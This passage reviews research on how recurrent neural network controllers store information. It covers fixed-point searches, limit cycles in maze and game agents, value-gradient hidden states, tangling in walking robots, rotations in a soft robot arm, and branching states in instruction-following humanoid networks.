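After switching, the unit stays at +0.96 until a long enough pulse below −0.533 sends it back. Any constant input between −0.533 and +0.533 preserves both stable states, so the unit shows hysteresis, meaning that its value depends on its history.

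A robot could remember a goal in the same way. In Meeden's "light as food" task, a unit with a self-connection of 2 could store the goal if its input were strongly negative in bright light, strongly positive in dim light and weak in between. A value near +0.96 would then mean "seek", and the car would keep seeking at intermediate light levels.

The goal-like units in three of Meeden's later networks may have worked this way. One could test this by freezing the sensor readings at a middle level and starting the whole network once from a "seek" state and once from an "avoid" state. If the goal-like unit only followed the readings, it would reach the same value from both starts.

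### Searching for fixed points

In a network with hundreds of units, nobody can find the fixed points by hand. Running the network under a constant input until it stops finds stable fixed points but misses saddles. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds both. In discrete time, it minimizes half the squared difference between a state and its successor:

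$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

Here $F$ is the network's whole update rule and $x$ is held constant. Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where the speed of the state replaces the difference, but they note that the method extends easily to discrete time.

The researcher runs the network on its task and picks some of the recorded states as starting points. An optimization program then adjusts each one to reduce $q$. If $q$ reaches zero, to within numerical precision, the resulting state is a fixed point. The program can find a saddle because it reduces $q$ instead of following the network's own dynamics, which would carry the state away from it. The researcher then computes the Jacobian at each fixed point.

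Sometimes the search stops at a minimum where $q$ is still above zero. Sussillo and Barak call this a ghost of a fixed point. The one-unit memory has one at $x = 0.6$. The negative fixed points have disappeared, but $q$ still has a minimum at $h = -0.74$, where the state moves only 0.034 per step, so the unit takes 12 steps to switch. A dense patch on a plot may therefore be a ghost, where the state slows down without stopping.

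Sussillo and Barak tried the search on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three bits, each set by brief pulses on its own input. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. They then tested one of the saddles by varying the height of the pulse that flips a bit. As the height increased, the path came closer to the saddle, until the state crossed to the other memory.

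The team plotted the paths and fixed points on the first three principal components, which clearly showed the network's eight memories. But these components captured little of the input pulses' effect, because the pulses moved the state mainly along other directions. To show how a pulse pushes the state towards the saddle, the team had to plot one component against the input direction.

A network can also do its task without a stable fixed point for every memory. In a second example, a network of 100 units learned to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. Over 1,000 seconds the state drifted along the sheet, but a trial took only about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered.

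The search can miss fixed points, and which ones it finds depends on where it starts. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from six states near the average activity of each of two rhythms. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts from 10,000 states from the network's normal operation. The larger search is more likely to find a saddle between two behaviours.

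Even a long search may miss some fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes a type of network whose fixed points can all be computed exactly. In one such network with 17 fixed points, an approximate algorithm given as much computation as the exact method generally failed to find them all. Sussillo and Barak's algorithm is different, but this result is a good reason not to conclude that a network lacks a fixed point just because a search found none.

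### Frozen inputs and the closed loop

All of this holds the input constant, whereas a moving robot changes its own input. The one-unit memory shows how much difference this can make. Put it in a robot on a straight track, let its output set the robot's velocity, and let its sensor report the robot's position $s$ with the sign reversed:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.1\,h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t - s_{t+1})$$

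The network has no cycles when the reading is held constant, whatever its value. A larger $h$ always gives a larger next $h$, so the state keeps moving in the direction it starts until it settles at a fixed point.

With the loop closed, the robot moves back and forth indefinitely between about +0.85 and −0.85, and a round trip takes about 40 steps. While $h$ is positive, the robot moves right and its reading falls, until the positive stable state disappears and $h$ turns negative. The robot then moves left until the negative stable state disappears and $h$ turns positive again. The joint system of position and hidden state has only one fixed point, at $s = 0$ and $h = 0$. Its eigenvalues, 1.77 and 1.13, are both above 1, so the point is unstable and the robot can't settle there. The two stable states of the frozen network are not fixed points of the joint system, because the robot is moving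 in both.

The frozen analysis still explains why the robot turns. It suggests that the turn should come at a position of about 0.53, where the positive stable state disappears. The robot overshoots to 0.85 because it keeps moving during the several steps the unit needs to switch. A slower robot would turn closer to 0.53. Freezing the input is a good approximation if the network settles much faster than the readings change.

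A plot of the hidden state alone would show a point going up and down a line. The loop appears only when position is added as a second axis.

Huang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 64 units to balance a simulated pendulum. When the network received only the angle, its hidden states formed a ring on the first two principal components, with position on the ring corresponding to the angle. The network had a stable fixed point for the upright pendulum and an unstable one for the hanging pendulum. The stability is reversed in the pendulum itself, which without a motor falls from upright and comes to rest hanging down.

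These results don't conflict, because one concerns the network and the other the pendulum. Whether the pendulum stays upright depends on how the two interact. Across five training runs, the closer the stable fixed point was to its final position, the closer the controller's reward was to its final level. This is evidence that the fixed point matters for balancing, although training could have improved both without one affecting the other.

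In Pasemann's obstacle-avoiding robot, six of the eight hidden neurons have no direct connection to the motors, but the joint analysis must still include them because they can affect later commands. A small change $d$ that does not alter the current command becomes approximately $Jd$ one step later, and it alters the command at that step if $VJd$ is not zero.

The robot's controller shows this indirect influence in the neurons that receive its sensor signals. They have self-connections above 1, like the one-unit memory, and these self-connections control how far the robot turns at a wall. However, a controller with only two neurons avoids obstacles about as well as the whole controller.

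### Cycles in mazes and video games

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for cycles in the joint system of controller and surroundings. The controllers moved through mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, seeing only the nearest 3 × 3 squares, or played games from Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. They were plain recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba, a newer design whose state update is linear for a given input. The team trained them with proximal policy optimization, which follows a gradient to adjust the weights for more reward, or with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well.

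Each controller attempted the same maze or level several times in a row. Once its behaviour had settled, its hidden states traced a closed loop on the principal components. The team found such loops with every kind of network and both training methods.

Returning the agent to the start makes its position repeat. Clearing its hidden state each time would have made the hidden states repeat for the same trivial reason, so the experimenters kept the hidden state from one attempt to the next. The pseudocode for maze training clears it after a failed attempt, but this makes no difference once the agent reliably reaches the goal.

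Li and colleagues also checked the loops in the full state space, where a path that looks closed on a plot might turn out to be open. The distance between the hidden states at the start and end of a cycle was about $10^{-5}$. They then ran pairs of nearly identical simulations and measured how the distance $\delta$ between them changed over $K = 1{,}000$ steps:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1} \ln \frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}$$

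Trained controllers mostly gave negative values, which means the runs converged, while random networks gave positive ones. A stable fixed point would also give a negative value, so a negative value is evidence of stability but not of a cycle in particular. The evidence for a cycle comes from the closed paths.

The team also added noise to the hidden state and watched the path return to its loop. They computed the principal components from the undisturbed run only, so these plots might not show a lasting change in another direction. They say the stream of observations was otherwise unchanged. If they replayed recorded observations, they tested the network under a fixed sequence of inputs rather than in a closed loop.

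Li and colleagues also checked stability at each of 50 states along a cycle, but this check is weaker than it looks. They treated the network as a continuous-time system and found that all the eigenvalues had negative real parts. That is the right criterion in continuous time, where the relevant matrix is $J - I$ ($I$ being the identity matrix). But the controllers update in discrete steps, so the eigenvalues of $J$ must have absolute values below 1. The alternating unit $h_t = \tanh(-2h_{t-1})$ has an unstable fixed point at 0, yet it passes the continuous-time test there with an eigenvalue of −3.

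Li and colleagues explain the loops with a theorem. Suppose the inputs repeat every $T$ steps, and each step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states in some region by at most $c$, where $c$ is below 1. If the states stay in that region, each repetition of the inputs multiplies the distance between them by at most $c^T$, so they all converge on one repeating path.

A loop by itself is little evidence of what a network has learned, because any network in which the effect of the starting state fades will loop when its inputs loop, and so will a network with no memory at all. To find the loops that the controller could sustain, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one settled attempt and played them repeatedly to the network from 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the resulting loops produced different actions from those that had led to the observations. In the real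 maze, such actions would have changed what the agent saw and broken the loop. The team calls these loops "ghost orbits", which are unrelated to the ghosts of fixed points. Only a few tight clusters of loops reproduced the right actions.

The filter removes loops that exist only because of the replay, but the remaining loops do not necessarily store information, since a controller that chose its actions from the current observation alone would also pass. Transplanting hidden states gives better evidence of memory. In the maze task, a GRU controller usually took about 250 steps to settle on an efficient route. When the team started it with a hidden state from a settled cycle, it took about 50.

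To find out which part of the hidden state mattered, they used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for directions in two data sets that vary together. They compared the average hidden state of each cycle with maps of the agent's routes. When they kept only the best-matched directions and randomized the rest, the result was still about 50 steps. When they randomized only the best-matched directions, it went back to about 250. So these directions contain information about the route that the controller uses. The team reports this experiment for only one combination of task, network and training method.

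They also found that similar routes had similar cycles. In three settings, distances between routes correlated with distances between cycles at 0.75 to 0.95. As a control, they generated random hidden states that produced the same actions, and the match largely disappeared. But similar routes also give the agent similar observations, and the random states were unrelated to those observations. Feeding the same observations to an untrained network would have been a fairer control, because it would show how much of the match comes from the inputs.

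Li and colleagues call the cycles "surprisingly universal". The cycles appear across different networks and training methods, but all the tasks involve repeated attempts at the same level, and none involves a robot. In Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with moving opponents or prey, disturbed controllers took much longer to return to a stable pattern. Li and colleagues acknowledge that continuous control without repeated attempts might produce fixed points or chaos instead. A walking robot also repeats its movements, but its rhythm comes from its body and controller rather than from an experimenter returning it to the start. It is not yet known whether the same cycles would appear there.

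### Hidden states as value gradients

It is not obvious what the coordinates of a controller's stable cycle represent. Li and colleagues relate them to the agent's route. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose instead that a hidden state can represent how future costs would change if the robot's physical state changed slightly.

Let $V(s)$ be the lowest total future cost that a controller can achieve from physical state $s$. Its gradient, $\lambda = \nabla_s V(s)$, which control theorists call the co-state, has one entry for each physical variable. (This $\lambda$ is neither an eigenvalue nor Li and colleagues' measure of convergence.) If leaning slightly further forward would make a fall much more likely, the entry for forward lean is large.

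The theory assumes that the motor command $a$ enters the robot's equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot{s} = k(s) + G(s)\,a$$

If the cost of effort is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^{\top}Ra$, and the motors have no limits, the best command is

$$a = -R^{-1} G(s)^{\top} \lambda$$

A controller that tracked $\lambda$ would therefore have most of the information it needs to act. Along the best path, $\lambda$ follows an equation that is linear in $\lambda$ apart from an added term. Mamba and several related networks update their hidden states by a rule of the same form, but LSTMs and GRUs do not, because their gates depend on the previous hidden state.

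Leeftink and colleagues prove that a network of the right form can maintain $h = T\lambda$, where $T$ is a fixed matrix. The proof assumes that the network observes the complete physical state, starts from the right hidden state and has suitable weights. With incomplete observations, the result is exact only for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The theory also requires $V$ to be differentiable, which it may not be when a foot hits the ground. The proof shows that a network could represent the value gradient, but it doesn't establish that training leads to this.

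The usual view is that the hidden state represents an estimate of the robot's physical state. In the linear case, the two views are hard to tell apart because $\lambda$ is a matrix times the physical state. Leeftink and colleagues therefore used a nonlinear task, in which the controller had to bring a two-variable oscillator to rest while observing only one variable. They computed the optimal $\lambda$ for 500 runs and measured how well a linear formula could predict it from the hidden states. For comparison, they predicted $\lambda$ from the true physical state.

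The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\lambda$ that the formula predicts. The figure in brackets is the difference from the prediction based on the physical states each controller visited.

| Network | Trained on reward only | Trained with an added co-state target |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 (−0.140) | 0.932 (+0.066) |
| GRU | 0.870 (+0.003) | 0.950 (+0.088) |
| Linear recurrent unit | 0.865 (+0.008) | 0.867 (+0.033) |
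| S6, the cell used in Mamba | 0.909 (+0.049) | 0.920 (+0.060) |

Trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly did better than the physical state. The added target trained the hidden state to predict the gradient of the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. This helped most in the LSTM and GRU, which lack the form the theory requires. The training target therefore mattered more than the type of network.

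The hidden states' advantage over the physical state is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the comparison uses a linear formula and $\lambda$ is a nonlinear function of the state in this task. A network that computed many nonlinear functions of the state for other reasons could have the same advantage. Hidden states from an untrained network with the same inputs would be a useful baseline.

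Leeftink and colleagues then trained controllers for two simulated humanoid robots. The Berkeley humanoid had to follow speed commands over rough ground, and the Unitree H1 had to follow speed commands and a set gait on flat ground. Over ten training runs per condition, the added target raised the average reward of the GRU, LSTM and S6 controllers on both robots, though S6 improved only slightly. It also stabilized the GRU's training on the Berkeley humanoid.

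These gains show that the added target helps training, but not that ordinary walking controllers represent value gradients. The team did not compute the optimal $\lambda$ for the humanoids, so it could not compare $\lambda$ with their hidden states. The target was also only an approximation, the critic's gradient with respect to the sensor readings instead of the full physical state.

A looping path could mean that the hidden state tracks the robot's physical state or that it tracks the value gradient. If the robot repeats the same steps under the same costs, both repeat, so a hidden state that followed either would trace a loop. The two accounts differ when two physical states have the same value gradient. Under the strict form of the value-gradient account, $h = T\lambda$, the hidden states would be identical, while a network that tracked the physical state would have a different hidden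 state for each.

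## What projections have shown in walking, reaching and instructed robots

Many of the loops described so far came from mazes and video games, but researchers have also plotted the hidden states of networks that control legs, arms and small humanoid robots. The plotted paths form loops when a robot walks, turn within a plane when an arm reaches, and branch when a robot receives an instruction. The movement or the sensor readings alone could produce any of these shapes, so the value of each finding depends on how well the researchers ruled out both explanations.

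### One loop per stride

Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, trained a controller for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. At every step the network receives 176 numbers, including the body's velocity and orientation, the desired velocity, the angles and speeds of the 12 joints, and 140 depth measurements. Two feedforward layers pass this information to 128 LSTM cells, whose output sets the 12 joint torques. The researchers trained the controller on increasingly difficult terrain, with noisy sensors and random pushes.

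The team recorded the cell states and torques 50 times a second. To average over many strides, they aligned the strides at the moment the right front foot left the ground. They scaled each cell's state to a variance of 1 before the principal component analysis.

When the robot walked forward at 2 metres per second, the cell states traced a nearly circular loop on the leading components. The torques traced a figure eight with two sharp bends. Rush and colleagues do not say in their main text how much of the variance these components explain, so the plots may omit much of it.

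The loop alone is unsurprising, because the network's inputs include the joint angles, which repeat with every stride. Rush and colleagues therefore pushed one walking robot by changing its body's velocity for a single time step. The cell states left the loop and returned within one or two strides, which the team takes as confirmation of a stable limit cycle. But the push also changed the network's inputs through the body, so the return shows only that the robot and network together are stable, at least in this one run. Testing whether the network's own dynamics help restore the rhythm would require disturbing the cell states directly.

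### Tangling

Rush and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the controller's activity has a property that neuroscientists had found in monkeys. When a monkey turns a pedal by hand, the activity of its motor cortex seldom passes through similar states that lead in different directions. The activity of its muscles often does. Neuroscientists call this property tangling, and measure it with

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot h_t - \dot h_{t'} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_t - h_{t'} \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

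Here $h_t$ is the recorded state, and $\dot h_t$ is its rate of change, computed as the change since the previous time step divided by the step length. $Q(t)$ is high if at some other moment $t'$ the state was similar but was changing very differently. The constant $\varepsilon$, set to a tenth of the total variance, prevents division by zero when two states coincide.

Three simple paths show how the measure behaves. In each of them, time runs from 0 to $2\pi$ over one loop:

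| Path | Coordinates | Largest $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | $\sin t, \; \cos t$ | 0.98 |
| Flat figure eight | $\sin t, \; \sin 2t$ | 40 |
| Figure eight with a third dimension | $\sin t, \; \sin 2t, \; \cos t$ | 11.7 |

The flat figure eight passes through its centre twice per loop, in different directions. The third coordinate is 1 on one pass and −1 on the other, so the path no longer crosses itself and its tangling falls by about 70%. A network can similarly use extra dimensions to separate two moments that look the same in its motor commands.

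Low tangling should help a network resist noise. If the input is constant, the rate of change depends only on the state. If moving the state by a small distance $d$ also changes that rate by at most $Ld$, then $Q$ can't exceed $L^2$. A network would therefore need an $L$ of at least 6.3 to produce a path with a $Q$ of 40, so somewhere a small error in the state would change the rate by more than six times the size of the error. A circle needs an $L$ of only about 1. Rush and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained to follow less tangled paths tolerated more noise. Low tangling doesn't guarantee this tolerance, though, because $Q$ is computed only from states on the path, and noise pushes the network off it.

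The argument is also weaker when the input changes, as it does in a walking robot. The same hidden state can move in two different directions when the sensor readings differ, without the network being unstable. Neuroscientists therefore expect low tangling in systems that largely drive themselves, but accept high tangling in muscles, which follow outside commands.

In the robot, the cell states were less tangled than the torques. Rush and colleagues measured tangling across all the cells instead of on the plotted components, so the result does not depend on the projection. But they compared 128 cells with 12 torques. Reducing 128 numbers to 12 can easily bring distant states close together, so some increase in tangling is likely whatever the network has learned. Comparing the torques with random 12-dimensional projections of the cell states would show how much of the difference remains when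 both have the same number of dimensions.

In one variation, the network received its own last torques as extra inputs, and tangling increased. This fits the idea that a controller relies less on smooth internal dynamics when its inputs carry more information about where it is in the stride. It is also a reason not to treat low tangling as a universal feature of walking controllers, since feeding back torques is a common design choice.

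### Walking in other directions and at other speeds

The team then compared moving forwards with moving backwards, moving left with moving right, and turning left with turning right while walking forwards. For each movement, they averaged 10 seconds of data from 100 simulated robots. The torque paths for opposite movements overlapped, while the loops of cell states lay in separate regions.

In monkeys, muscle activity circles in opposite directions for forward and backward pedalling, but motor cortex activity circles in the same direction for both. In the robot, by contrast, both the torques and the cell states reversed direction. Loops that run in opposite directions would be highly tangled if they overlapped, and the robot's cell states avoided tangling only because the loops were far apart.

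The desired velocity could account for much of that distance. It is an input that stays constant throughout each condition, so it can shift a whole loop to one side, much as carbot's goal unit could separate its seeking and avoiding states.

Rush and colleagues also varied the forward speed from 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second in seven steps, and the stride rate rose from about 1.8 to 2.3 per second. The loops kept their shape but grew larger. On the first three components, they did not form the neat stack that earlier work had found in monkeys and in networks trained to reproduce muscle activity.

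To look for a stack, the team averaged the cell states at each speed and searched components 3 to 12 for the direction along which the seven averages differed most. When they plotted this "speed axis" with the first two components, the loops formed a stack ordered by speed. Components beyond the third sometimes contributed heavily to the axis, so the standard plot had missed part of the difference. Because the axis was chosen to make the gaps between loops as large as possible, the gaps are not a finding in themselves. The ordering is more interesting because the search did not use the order of the speeds. But desired speed is an input here too, and raising it from 0.8 to 2.0 will tend to push the cell states steadily in one direction.

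Controllers trained from different random initial weights used different cells but had nearly identical loops and stacks. These results therefore depend less on the particular network than the single plot from carbot does. They also agree with the finding that loops appear across many networks and training methods in mazes and games.

### A recurrent state for robots with different bodies

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses one network for a whole family of four-legged robots. The network is a world model, which learns to predict the next observations and rewards. A controller then trains entirely on those predictions instead of on the simulated robots. The recurrent state follows

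$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \mu)$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $z_{t-1}$ is a compact, partly random description of the last observation. The list $\mu$ describes the robot's body, including its leg lengths, the distances between its hips, its mass and the strength of its motors. The controller receives both $h_t$ and $z_t$.

The design is based on the idea that the laws of motion change smoothly with body shape, while the best way to walk may change abruptly. Training took about half as many simulated steps as it did for a controller that received $\mu$ directly and had no world model. The two performed similarly on the robots they were trained on, but the world-model approach did better on new robots, and its controllers also worked on real hardware.

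This equation limits what a projection of $h_t$ could reveal. Since $\mu$ is constant for each robot and enters at every step, the recurrent states could form a separate group for each body even if the network itself had inferred nothing about bodies. The observations include the robot's velocity and the desired velocity, which would easily explain a smooth gradation by speed within each group.

The researchers argue that supplying $\mu$ means the recurrent state $h_t$ doesn't have to store fixed properties such as limb length, so it can track changing ones such as velocity and foot contact. This suggests a more useful comparison, made after subtracting each robot's average $h_t$ from its path. If the researchers are right, the paths of different robots should then lie close together at the same phase of a stride. Large remaining differences would mean that $h_t$ also depends on the body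 in a way that a constant shift can't describe.

### Rotations in a reaching arm

Walking repeats, so a loop in the hidden states is unsurprising. But in monkeys, motor cortex activity also rotates during a single reach, which does not repeat. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm to study why.

The arm is a chain of rigid segments joined by stretchy membranes. Twelve artificial muscles contract when an electric current heats them. The controller has a linear input layer, 512 LSTM units and a linear output layer that sets the 12 currents. The team trained it in simulation by trial and error, penalising distance from the target and use of current, and giving a bonus for coming within 2 millimetres of the target. They varied the simulated muscles' properties during training so that the controller would also work on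 the real arm.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the controller with different feedback. Every version received the target position, plus the position of the arm's tip, the muscle lengths, the joint angles, or some combination of these. For some versions that did not receive the tip's position, a second network predicted it from muscle lengths or joint angles. On the real arm, the average error was below 5 millimetres for all versions that received the tip's actual or predicted position. A version that received only the target position and muscle lengths failed to reach the target.

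The team also tested the arm with damage that was absent from training, disabling one muscle, then two in different layers of the arm, then three in the same layer. The controller that received the tip's position still kept its error below 5 millimetres without retraining. It also received the target's position, so it could have done this by correcting the arm until the two positions matched, without detecting which muscle had failed.

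### Preparation and execution

In monkeys, motor cortex activity before a reach lies mostly in directions that don't affect the muscles. Chen and colleagues report a similar division in the arm's controller. They treated the first 5 of 60 recorded time points, about 1.2 seconds, as preparation and the rest as execution. The first principal components of the two phases, which each explained about 20% of the variance, were almost at right angles.

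A right angle between two directions is less surprising in many dimensions than in two. The team measured this angle after reducing the 512 units to 30 components. Two random directions in 30 dimensions are about 82° apart on average, so an angle near 90° is close to what we would expect by chance if all directions were equally likely.

Chen and colleagues also compared whole subspaces, keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance in each phase. More than half of each phase's variance lay outside the other phase's subspace. The short preparation phase may partly explain this result. The average activity over its five time points varies along at most four dimensions, and a space that small could easily miss more than half of the execution activity in a network of 512 units.

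The arm's first 1.2 seconds, called "preparation," may also partly reflect the network settling after the start of a run, or the time the muscles need to heat up. In monkey experiments, the animal usually sees the target and waits for a signal to move, so researchers can tell preparation from movement, but the arm's task has no such signal. Varying the delay between showing the target and allowing the arm to move would separate preparation from these other effects.

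Stronger evidence comes from how the activity relates to the output. The team approximated the change from one hidden state to the next with a linear rule, which fitted well ($R^2$ between 0.9 and 1.0). During preparation, most of the activity ran along directions that barely changed the muscle currents, then during execution it turned towards directions that changed them more. Removing the most important patterns from the linear rule sharply reduced performance, although those patterns were not strongly aligned with the output. A plot chosen only to match the arm's movement could therefore miss activity that the movement later depends on.

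### Measuring the rotation

Chen and colleagues looked for rotation using jPCA, which fits a purely rotational rule to the scores on the leading principal components. They measured the angle between the state and its rate of change in the plane of strongest rotation. An angle of 90° means the state is circling the origin, and 0° means it is moving straight outwards. The angles clustered around 90° for every version of the feedback, both in single reaches and when the tip followed a circle, in simulation and on the real arm.

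Angles near 90° result partly from how jPCA selects its plane. The fit also used 30 components, which gives the rotational rule 435 adjustable numbers, compared with 15 for the more usual six. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two controls.

The rotational rule fitted the real recording significantly better than it fitted 100 artificial data sets that matched the recording's covariances across units, reaches and time but had no further structure. This makes it unlikely that the result came from smooth activity alone, which is known to produce misleading jPCA results.

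The other control, a feedforward network trained on the same task, had weaker and less consistent rotations and reached less accurately. The difference held across several random starts. Within the recurrent controller, the LSTM layer rotated clearly, but the input layer and the muscle currents did not. So the rotation does not simply copy the movement or the sensor readings. But the feedforward network's less accurate movements also gave it different sensor readings from the recurrent one. Playing both networks the same recorded inputs would remove that difference.

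The team also compared arms with 3, 6 and 12 independent muscle commands, although three are enough to position the tip. Rotations were most consistent and reaching was most accurate with 12. Consistent rotations and accurate reaching also appeared together during training, at around the 2,000th episode. These comparisons cannot show that rotation improves accuracy, since a better controller may develop both for some other reason. The feedforward networks also improved suddenly during training, although their rotations stayed weak.

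### What the rotation does to the arm

Chen and colleagues argue that the rotation produces sideways corrections. To test this, they took the first axis of the jPCA plane, converted it back into activity for the 512 units, and held that activity constant for 60 steps while the output layer drove the arm. The arm consistently moved at close to a right angle to the reach.

This test directly shows what a direction in state space does to a body, including the effects of muscles and joints, which computing $V v_k$ leaves out. But the substituted activity was constant, so the test shows the effect of pushing along one axis, not of rotating. Chance is again a possible explanation, because in three dimensions half of all randomly chosen directions lie between 60° and 120° from a given reach. The finding would be stronger if constant activity of the same overall size along other axes moved the arm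 at a wider range of angles.

Some evidence supports a special role for the rotational directions. With only three control channels, the movement was often far from a right angle to the reach. The directions most useful for predicting the arm's remaining distance from the target ($R^2$ of 0.8–0.9) were largely separate from the rotational ones ($R^2$ below 0.15). In recordings of 141 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, the rotational signal likewise corresponded to sideways swings around the path of the hand.

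Finally, the team ranked the LSTM units by how strongly they contributed to the rotation and cut the connections of the highest-ranked ones. This increased reaching error more than cutting the connections of randomly chosen units did. The result shows that the highest-ranked units matter for reaching, but it is weaker evidence that the rotation itself matters. A unit that contributes to the rotation can also carry information about the target, and the highest-ranked units may have been the most active ones. Equally active units that contribute little to the rotation would be a better comparison than randomly chosen ones.

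The network's activity fell as the team added sensors for richer feedback, even where the reach stayed accurate. The team measured this activity by summing the squared activity of the 512 units and averaging the sum over each reach. The electrical work done on the muscles stayed about the same. Two controllers can therefore reach equally well with quite different amounts of internal activity, and the arm's path and energy use would not reveal the difference.

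### A path that branches at each word

Hidden states are most informative when the robot is idle. Ten years before the reaching study, Yamada, Murata and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical Integration of Language and Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network*, trained a network for NAO, a small humanoid robot, to follow instructions about two coloured bells. "Point left slowly" names a side, but "hit red fast" names only a colour, so the robot has to look at the bells to find out which arm to use. If both bells are the same colour, the instruction gives both colour and side. The eight behaviours combine pointing or hitting, left or right, and slowly or fast.

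The network has two groups of recurrent units that change at different rates. The summed input $u$ of each unit follows

$$u_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)u_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\tau}\,(\text{weighted inputs at step } t)$$

A unit with a large $\tau$ changes slowly. The bottom layer has 80 units with $\tau = 2$ and connects to the words, the camera information and the ten arm joints. The top layer has 30 units with $\tau = 12$ and connects only to the bottom layer. The team recorded arm movements and bell colours on the real robot, added the words on a computer, and trained the network to predict what came next.

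They then ran the trained network on a computer, feeding its predicted joint angles back in as inputs. They analysed the best of ten networks, averaging the summed inputs of the top-layer units over all the episodes that led to the same behaviour. The first principal component explained 28.3% of the variance. The paths started together on this component, then split at the verb, at the word for the bell, and at the adverb, which left eight branches. All eight returned to the start after the robot had acted.

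The robot's arms do not move during the instruction, so the branches can't reflect its movement. When the instruction ends, the robot's posture is the same in every case and the words are no longer present as inputs, so the network's state has to hold the information about which behaviour comes next. The bottom layer does not hold this information, because its activity reflects each word only while that word is present.

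The branches also depend on the meaning of the words as well as the words themselves. "Red" can refer to the left or the right bell, and the path took the correct branch in each case. When both bells were the same colour, the path did not split at the colour word and branched only when the side was named.

The team checked the arrangement in the full 30-dimensional space. For example, they drew a line from each hitting behaviour to the pointing behaviour that matched it in side and speed, and compared the directions of the four lines by their cosine, which is 1 for parallel lines and 0 for lines at right angles:

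| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Among the four point–hit lines | At least 0.972 |
| Among the four left–right lines | At least 0.938 |
| Among the four slow–fast lines | At least 0.977 |
| Point–hit with left–right | 0.079 |
| Point–hit with slow–fast | 0.075 |
| Left–right with slow–fast | 0.035 |

The eight states form the corners of a slightly skewed box, with a separate direction for each choice. Some of this regularity may come from the inputs, since each word has its own input unit. This explains the left–right direction less well, because the network often had to work out the side from a colour word and the positions of the bells.

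### Waiting for the next instruction

Yamada and colleagues also tested whether the starting point is a fixed point. They let the network run without an instruction until the top layer settled, then added 1.0 to the summed input of one unit at a time, every 200 steps. The disturbance spread to other units and died away, and the arms hardly moved.

The team reports an average "reduction rate" of 97–98% per step. If this means that 97–98% of the distance remains after each step, as the long wait suggests, then by the eigenvalue formula given earlier, a disturbance takes 33 to 50 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. The pauses between training episodes lasted only 3 to 25 steps, so in ordinary use the next instruction would often arrive before the network had fully settled. This would help explain why, as the team observed, the previous episode slightly affected the path of the next.

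A network trained on half of the 144 combinations of behaviour, bells and wording generalized reasonably well to the other half. Its average error in joint angle was 0.0091 on the combinations it hadn't seen and 0.0069 on those it had, where each joint's range runs from −0.8 to 0.8. This suggests that the box-like arrangement does more than store memorized episodes, although the published box comes from the network trained on all 144 combinations.

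The choice of component matters in the bottom layer. The first four components mainly reflected the joint angles, so the team plotted component 8, which explained 3.0% of the variance, to show the words, bells and joints together.

### Postures as fixed points

A year later, the same group moved to LSTM networks and to instructions containing words such as "not", "and" and "or". In *Representation Learning of Logic Words by an RNN* (Yamada, Murata and colleagues, 2017), they simulated a robot with a coloured flag in each hand. "Red up true" means the arm with the red flag should go up, and "red up false" means it should go down. Each arm has only two positions, so the robot has four postures. The team tried networks of 50 to 300 units.

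As the robot moved through all four postures and back to the first, the first two principal components of its memory cells' activity roughly matched its posture. Each posture corresponded to a fixed point. An instruction pushed the state away from its current fixed point along the third component, and the state then settled at the fixed point for the required posture.

The first two components therefore add little to what a camera would record. Component 3 adds information in one case, when the correct response to an instruction was to stay still. In that case the state moved away from its fixed point and then returned to it, but an observer would see no response and could not tell whether the robot had processed the instruction.

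A separate projection, made just after the instruction with the posture and flags held constant, showed how the network combined the words. Components 1, 2 and 3 reflected "up" or "down", the colour, and "true" or "false". Component 4 reflected what the arm had to do, with "up true" and "down false" on one side and "up false" and "down true" on the other. The required action depends on both the "up" or "down" word and the "true" or "false" word, so the network had to compute it. A plot of only the three largest components would not have shown this.

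### Choosing an arm after "or"

The instruction "green or blue up true" provides the clearest case of a hidden state containing information that the visible facts don't. The robot holds a green and a blue flag with both arms down, and may raise either. In such cases, the 300-unit network raised the left arm in 45.4% of trials and the right arm in 52.5%, and failed in the rest.

To find out what decides which arm the robot raises, Yamada and colleagues gave it the same instruction, in the same posture and with the same flags, after 2,048 different sequences of earlier episodes. The memory-cell states formed an arch. States on one side of the arch led the robot to raise its left arm, and states on the other side led it to raise its right. When the state was at the top, the movement was briefly unstable before the network settled on one arm.

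The posture, the flags and the instruction were always the same, so they can't predict the choice here, but the side of the arch can. The first component explained as much as 97.9% of the variance because almost everything else was constant. No single unit followed this component closely.

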